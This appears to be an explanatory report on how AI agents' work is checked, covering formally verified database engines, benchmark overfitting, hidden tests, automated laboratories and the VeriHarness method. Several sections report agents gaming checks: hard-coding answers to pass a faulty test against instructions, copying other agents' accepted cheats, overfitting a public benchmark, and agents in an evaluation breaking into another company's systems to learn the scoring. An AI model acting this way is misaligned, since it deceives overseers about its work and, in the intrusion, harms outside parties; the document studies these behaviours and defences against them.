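The first engines were very slow in 79% of the attack runs and 24% of the unseen runs, although every engine had a valid proof. The extra step removed these failures and slowed the engines only slightly on the original database. The unseen databases are the better test, because the agents had built the attack databases themselves. However, most of the unseen databases were altered versions of TPC-H, and the types of query were the same. The largest speedups, from 22 to 61 times, still come from engines designed around one database.

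The proofs were valuable for the parts they covered. Lao and Trummer examined engines from Bespoke OLAP, a system whose agents rely on tests instead of proofs, and found wrong answers on valid data for 16 of 28 query types. One engine, for example, assumed that no order would have more than 64 lines.

### The hidden regex benchmark

Agents can also fit their work too closely to a public benchmark when no proof is involved. *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, by Luu, the programmer who ran the zstd experiment, describes an agent that spent a month speeding up a regex engine, a program that searches text for patterns. The agent could use a public benchmark suite, rebar, and its engine became heavily fitted to those tests. After Luu warned it that there was another benchmark it couldn't see, the agent made its optimisations more general, and performance on the hidden benchmark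 became acceptable, though not impressive.

The agent evidently could write more general code but had no reason to while only the public score counted. Luu gives no detailed figures for the change, and this is only one project. A later experiment with the same engine shows how misleading a few convenient examples can be. When Luu added the engine to a search tool, some very simple searches ran two to four times faster, but a representative set of unseen searches ran only about 7% faster.

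### Cheating that spreads between agents

The GenDB-V agents followed their rules but still produced engines of limited use. Agents also break rules to pass a check. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how such cheating spreads, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem with several visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited changing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test or report that the test was faulty, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

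In most of the experiments, the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code, labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. In the first round, 33% of the agents cheated, although the record was still empty. In a further experiment, Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When the instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams whose instructions left it out.

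Agents cheated far more once they saw someone else's cheat succeed. These results come from several of the experiments:

| What agents saw in the record | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged | 34% |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, so nearly all the agents in the last row saw a cheat labelled "rejected". Rejecting a cheat isn't enough if other agents can still read it.

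Vaid offers two explanations for why agents copied cheats, and both could be true. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, which would explain why they copied the same cheat more often with the label than without it. The record also gives them working code for a test that no honest solution can pass, which would explain why many copied even rejected cheats.

Cheating sometimes carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem given in the same conversation with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. Starting a new session may therefore limit this carryover.

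Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. In one experiment without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 did after two. But once the record showed a cheat labelled "accepted", 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

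Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that the test had accepted. But Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the task.

The tasks were also an extreme case, since the visible tests rejected every correct solution. With better tests, an agent could pass honestly and would have less reason to cheat. Most of the experiments also began with a cheat Vaid planted, so they show how cheating spreads more clearly than how often it starts.

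Agents can also target the evaluation itself. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into another company's systems, apparently to learn how OpenAI was scoring them.

### Fixed specifications

An agent that can change its specification can make its task easier, so someone else should set the specification before the agent starts. In GenDB-V, an ordinary program translates the database queries into formal requirements, which the agents can read but not change. Fixed code then calls the agent's function and requires it to satisfy the theorem for all permitted inputs, so the agent can't add an assumption or prove something about a function the engine never uses.

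Sometimes the agent needs to write part of the specification itself. GenDB-V's agents can invent new ways of storing data, so they have to define what it means for stored data S to represent a database D. A careless or dishonest definition could allow the storage to lose data. The system therefore requires a proof that the same stored data never represents two different databases:

represents(S, D₁) ∧ represents(S, D₂) ⇒ D₁ = D₂

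If an agent's storage discarded the customers' names, two databases that differed only in those names would be stored identically, and the proof would fail. The agent can choose the design because a fixed theorem limits the errors the design can contain.

### Separate checkers

A checker should run where the agent can't alter it. GenDB-V verifies submissions in an isolated environment and rejects any code that skips a proof step. It also compiles the engine in the same run that verifies it, so the agent can't have one program verified and submit another.

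De Moura applies the same principle to Lean, whose kernel has to reject invalid input from any source. After the Collatz incident, some people suggested restricting the Lean features that had let the disproof reach the kernel's bug. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could reach the bug without those features, for example by writing Lean's compiled files directly.

Isolating a checker stops an agent from editing it but not from exploiting a bug in it, and the Lean bug could be exploited even through Comparator. Isolation also wouldn't stop most of the cheats in Vaid's experiments, since an agent can write code just to pass a known test without editing the test.

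### Hidden tests

Vaid recommends that a system label work "accepted" only after it passes hidden tests. An agent that doesn't know the test inputs can't write special code for them. But a hidden test loses its value if the agent can keep trying it. Each pass or fail reveals up to one bit of information, so 20 verdicts could distinguish among about a million possibilities. Developers can limit the number of attempts, return less detail, or use new tests for the final decision.

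Hidden tests can also miss a cheat, depending on which inputs they use. In Vaid's tasks, a program could be correct on every input except the one in the faulty test. Hidden tests would catch it only if they included that input with the right answer. No program could then pass both the visible and the hidden tests, so every agent would stall, and someone would have to look for the mistake in the tests.

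## Domains where checks are slow, partial or a matter of judgement

Hidden tests and isolated checkers help only if someone can write a check in the first place. Suppose an agent drafts a ten-year contract under which a mill will supply a bakery with flour. A program can confirm that every defined term has a definition and that the prices add up. The rest of the draft is hard to check, for several different reasons:

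- The check is expensive. A lawyer can read every statute the draft cites, but it may take a day.
- The verdict comes late. Only a court can settle whether the penalty clause is valid, and it will do so only if the two companies fall out.
- Nobody can observe the alternative. The bakery will never know whether a tougher draft would have got it a lower price.
- The goal is unclear. The owners may not have decided how much extra they would pay for a reliable supply.
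- Competent judges disagree. One lawyer may prefer plain wording where another wants more precision.

*Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task fuzzier the harder it is to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to tell whether the agent achieved it. A better check doesn't help when the goal is unclear, because someone first has to decide what the agent should achieve.

### Expensive checks and missing checks

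A check that is too expensive to run on every output can still be run on a sample. If an agent has drafted 1,000 contracts, a lawyer can read 50 chosen at random. If 10% of the contracts contain a serious error, the chance that the sample includes none of them is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The sample therefore shows whether the agent is reliable enough to use, though not which of the other 950 contracts are faulty. Developers can also use the lawyer's verdicts to train or calibrate a cheaper check. Some outcomes can't be checked however much developers spend, such as the price that a different draft would have achieved.

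Results that arrive late are only partly useful. Developers can train later models on how last year's sales forecasts turned out, but the agent that made a forecast had to choose its next action long before anyone could score it. Delays also slow revision, since ten rounds take five years if each result takes six months.

Some checks are quick but cover only part of the task. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) lists web search alongside coding and mathematics as work that is easier to check than to do, because a user can click a link to find out whether the page is real. Checking whether the page supports the claim takes longer, and checking whether the page is right takes longer still.

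### A ranking of checks

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks checks in eight tiers, based on whether a pass means that the claim is true and how hard it is for an agent to get a pass without being right.

| Tier | Check | Typical use | What a pass can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proof assistant | Theorem proving | A statement that differs from the intended one |
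| 2 | Executable tests | Coding | Faults on other inputs |
| 3 | Physical measurement or simulator | Automated laboratories, physics | A wrong explanation of a real result |
| 4 | Comparison with cited sources | Literature reviews | A conclusion that doesn't follow from the sources |
| 5 | Learned reward or other proxy score | Agents that optimise a metric | A higher score without better work |
| 6 | Human expert's judgement | Work shared by people and AI | Whatever the expert can't see |
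| 7 | Agreement between agents | Teams of agents | Mistakes the agents share |
| 8 | The model's own judgement | Models as judges | The model's own blind spots |

Medicine shows the limits of the fourth tier. An agent that predicts the outcome of a clinical trial cannot check its prediction until someone runs the trial. Developers therefore have such agents tie each conclusion to evidence that a reviewer can inspect. But a report on a chest X-ray can point to a real shadow on the lung and still give the wrong diagnosis.

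The middle of this ranking of verifiers is open to dispute. Learned rewards rank above human experts, although developers often train those rewards on people's preferences. The ranking also does not account for whether a verifier checks the relevant property. Test suites rank above physical measurements, but testing a battery's control software cannot establish how much charge the battery holds.

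A single system can also belong to several tiers, because its claims may be checked in different ways. An agent that schedules telescope time learns from the next observation whether its choice was good, but nothing in the loop checks its interpretation of a star's spectrum. Ding and colleagues warn that readers may trust the interpretation because the scheduling worked.

### An audit of research agents

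Ding and colleagues also examined 24 systems that carry out research, mostly in AI. They read each system's paper and recorded what an outside reviewer could inspect. Twenty systems had public code, but only nine came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Only nine had a reported method for checking that results were new.

Nine systems ran, or were said to run, a closed loop, in which the result of one experiment influences the next. In seven, the loop relied on an internal score, such as a benchmark result or an automated reviewer's rating. The developers of another claimed a closed loop but published nothing that demonstrated the feedback. The ninth was CAMEO, a materials platform from 2020 that uses physical measurements to select the next experiment. CAMEO predates agents built on language models, and none of the 22 systems from 2023 or later showed an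 externally validated check inside its loop.

This finding is narrow because the rule requires an outside measurement or independent checker to decide whether the system revises its hypothesis. A test of the final result doesn't count. Ding and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve and the Lean provers, whose evaluators score every candidate, as examples of good practice, but these systems are not among the 24.

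The sample is also small. Even if the 24 systems were a random selection, the true share that release seeds or execution records could be from about 21% to 57%. To test the ratings, a second person re-rated ten of the systems. The two raters agreed on what the developers had released for nine of the ten, but on novelty checks for only six and on the level of autonomy for only five. The second rater worked from abstracts alone, which probably explains some of the disagreement. Still, another team might not count exactly nine closed loops. The finding about missing seeds and records is more reliable, though nobody tested whether the public code runs.

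### Automated laboratories

In an automated laboratory, a program chooses a recipe, robots make a sample, an instrument measures it, and the program uses the result to choose the next recipe. MacLeod and colleagues (2019), whose work Ding and colleagues review, built such a system for thin films used in electronics. It varied the composition and processing of each film to find those that carry electric charge best. If a film measured worse than the program had predicted, the program went by the measurement and moved on to another recipe.

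Laboratory checks are hard to game but slow. A laboratory that makes 20 samples a day needs 50 days for 1,000 attempts, and an agent can't undo an experiment that has used up a rare material. The result applies only to the property the instrument measured and the range of recipes the agent tried.

When robots try to make a new compound, someone has to establish what they made. Chemists usually shine X-rays at the powder and compare the resulting pattern of peaks with patterns calculated for known structures. Different structures can give similar patterns. For example, two metals may alternate regularly in one crystal and occupy the same positions at random in another. If the software is set up to look for the regular version, it may report a new compound when the powder is a known, disordered one.

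In 2023, the team behind A-Lab, an automated laboratory for inorganic materials, announced that the lab had made dozens of compounds. Critics later questioned how the team had identified them. The robots had produced powders and the instruments had measured them, so the disagreement was about what the measurements meant.

A laboratory can reduce this risk by combining several kinds of measurement. Ament and colleagues (2021) heated samples with a laser, used optical spectroscopy to detect changes, and then confirmed the structure separately. They stabilised a form of bismuth oxide that would not normally last at room temperature. But a laboratory will still confuse two materials if none of its instruments can detect the difference between them.

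Language models now do some of the planning. ChatBattery, a 2025 system, proposes battery materials, and a laboratory then synthesises the final candidate. This is a real external check, but it comes only after the system has rejected most of its ideas by other means, so it can't show whether one of the rejected ideas was the best.

Robin, a biology system also from 2025, develops hypotheses from the literature and connects them to experiments. If such a system proposes a drug that protects cells in a dish, the experiment supports the claim that the drug works in those cells, but it doesn't test the model's explanation of why. That would take another experiment, such as blocking the supposed mechanism to see whether the protection disappears. A language model can write a convincing explanation for almost any result, so Ding and colleagues consider the gap between what is tested and what is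 claimed larger here than in earlier laboratories, which only searched for the best measurement.

### Work judged by people or rubrics

No instrument can measure the value of a research idea, so people usually rate ideas instead. Ding and colleagues describe an experiment in which Si and colleagues (2024) had experts compare research ideas from a language model and from human researchers without knowing which were which. The experts rated the model's ideas as more novel. In a follow-up, Si and colleagues (2025) had people carry out ideas from both sources, and the ideas rated highly novel did not hold up. Rating ideas one at a time also can't detect repetition, because a thousand proposals may each look new compared with published work but follow the same few templates.

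For legal, financial and office work, benchmarks often use a rubric, a list of things that a good answer must contain. A rubric for a merger memo might require the correct purchase price and a warning about a particular clause. Rubrics make grading more consistent, but an expert has to work out the answers before writing the list. An agent with a new task has no such list. In management, graders can use a rubric to assess a plan for opening a new branch, but not to determine whether the branch will make money.

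### VeriHarness

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VERIHARNESS*, tested how far a model can check such work without a rubric or a stronger model. The model first attempts the task ten times. It then examines its attempts, with access to the source files, tools for recalculating figures, and a library of common mistakes.

One of their examples asks for a company's revenue in 2025, with three attempts instead of ten. Two attempts give 100 million dollars and the third gives 120 million. The system proceeds as follows:

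1. One session of the model investigates the disagreement. It finds that the figure of 100 million comes from a draft and that the final report has 120 million.
2. A separate session challenges what all the attempts agree on. It finds that the company reports in euros, not dollars.
3. A third session reviews both findings and corrects the answer to 120 million euros.

A majority vote among an agent's attempts can return the wrong number in the wrong currency. On APEX-Agents, a set of banking, law and consulting tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that when all ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time.

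They tested the system on five benchmarks of long office and coding tasks. These are the average scores:

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote over ten attempts | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Checking with the same tools but without VeriHarness's procedure, then revising | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| VeriHarness, choosing one of the ten attempts | 51.6 | 53.7 |
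| VeriHarness, choosing and revising | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| The best of the ten attempts, chosen with the benchmark's own grader | 62.7 | 63.1 |

With revision, VeriHarness scored 6.2 points higher than a single attempt with Gemini and 6.4 points higher with Claude. Some of the gain came from access to evidence and some from the procedure for using it. When the system could only choose among the attempts, it often selected a worse answer than the best one available, and achieved less than a third of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought.

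Mistakes shared across attempts were the hardest to find. On APEX-Agents, choosing among attempts gained 6.1 points when Claude's ten attempts disagreed and only 0.6 when they agreed. In about 70% of the cases where the challenging session missed a shared mistake, it had checked a correct intermediate result and the mistake was in a later step. The session never rejected a claim that all ten attempts had right.

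The library of common mistakes can grow with experience. Zhang and colleagues let the model study its failures on some tasks, along with the graders' comments, and write new instructions for itself. When the library started empty, this raised the score on unseen APEX-Agents tasks by 11.0 points. On two benchmarks, the model independently arrived at the rule that recalculating a figure and getting the same answer doesn't confirm it.

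The project produced about 26,000 attempts for over $100,000, or roughly $40 for each set of ten before any checking, which is small next to a lawyer's fee. But the scores are too low for unattended work. When VeriHarness can't find a good answer, it still delivers its best version, along with a record of the evidence and unresolved questions that a person can use to decide what to check first.

### The limits of human checking

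If models can't check this work reliably, people have to. Christian Catalini of MIT argues that this will become the main constraint on the use of AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* defines two shares of all tasks:

m_A = the share of tasks i for which c_A(i) < w

m_H = the share of tasks i for which c_H(i) < B

Here c_A is the cost of having an agent do the task, w is the wage of a person who could do it instead, c_H is the cost of having an expert check the result, and B is the most anyone would pay for the check. Suppose an agent can draft a contract for $5, while a lawyer would charge $600. Checking the draft properly takes $300 of a lawyer's time, but the client will pay only $200 for the check. The task counts towards m_A but not m_H, so the client has good reason to use the agent and skip the check.

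Catalini expects c_A to keep falling while the time people need for checking hardly changes. A specialist who spends half an hour on each report can check 80 in a 40-hour week, however many the agents write. As a result, according to MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), companies may use agents that do well on visible measures such as speed and leave the rest of the agents' work unchecked, since others bear part of the risk. They may also automate the junior jobs in which future experts learn to recognise mistakes, although Catalini thinks AI could also train those experts faster.

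The argument is strongest where every result needs a fresh expert opinion. It is weaker for machine-checked proofs, where people can skip the proof and review the specification. Model reviewers might similarly save experts time on less formal work. *LLM verification* (2025) discusses Ryan Briggs's prediction that readers will rely more on researchers' reputations once there are too many papers to read. It argues in response that models may be better at refereeing papers than at writing them, which would help unknown researchers with good results. VeriHarness provides some evidence that models can improve on their own first drafts, but its record on shared mistakes suggests that they are not yet good enough to replace the expert.

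More human attention would not always solve the problem either, because a person's approval gives little assurance if they can't see the part of the work that contains the mistake. In a study by Wang and Wang (2026), summarised by Ding and colleagues, people guided a coding agent but saw only its program's output. The agent never completed a full task, because many faults can produce the same output. Once the feedback also drew on the code, the work began to converge on a solution.

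### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Verifier's law would predict such a gap. There is also direct evidence that open-ended research remains hard. Ding and colleagues review several 2026 benchmarks in which agents try to rediscover the findings of a published paper that is hidden from them. The best agents passed between a few per cent and about 20% of the time. They often failed because their evidence didn't match their conclusions.

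Performance on open-ended work is also improving. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports a steady rise in detailed scores. In the VeriHarness experiments, the same model did better on legal and financial work just by learning what to check.

These findings are compatible with a growing gap, because performance on open-ended tasks can rise while performance on checkable tasks rises faster. The gap is hard to measure because ten points on a proof benchmark and ten points on a rubric are not equal amounts of progress. *Benchmarking Real Work* also says that benchmarks contain too few fuzzy tasks, and it therefore gives limited weight to trends in time horizons.

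The type of check matters more than the size of the average gap to someone deciding what to delegate. The table gives rough ratings for typical projects, and individual tasks can differ greatly from them. For example, checking the arithmetic in a legal contract is more like checking ordinary software than like the rest of legal work.

| Domain | Soundness of a pass | Speed of a check | Coverage | Reversibility | What people still do |
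|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics in a proof assistant | Very high, apart from kernel bugs | Seconds to hours | The whole formal statement | Full | Choose problems and confirm that the statement is right |
| Software with proofs | Very high for the proved properties | Minutes to hours | The specification, but often not speed or timing leaks | Full before release | Write or review the specification |
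| Ordinary software | Moderate | Seconds to hours | The inputs and faults that the tests include | High before release, low for lost data | Decide what to test and judge the design |
| Chip design | High for equivalence proofs, moderate for simulation | Seconds to days | Stated properties and simulated situations | Full before manufacture, almost none after | Write the specification and approve manufacture |
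| Physical simulation | Limited by the simulator's fidelity | Seconds to days | Only the effects in the model | Full until someone builds the design | Compare the model with real measurements |
| Automated laboratories | High for the measured value, lower for its interpretation | Hours to weeks | The properties that the instruments detect | Low, since experiments use up samples | Choose the measurements and interpret them |
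| Law, consulting and research writing | Low to moderate | Minutes for a model, hours for an expert | The items on a rubric, or whatever a reviewer notices | High until someone signs or publishes | Check the sources and take responsibility |
| Management decisions | Low | Months to years | A few outcomes with many other causes | Often very low | Set the goals and make the decision |
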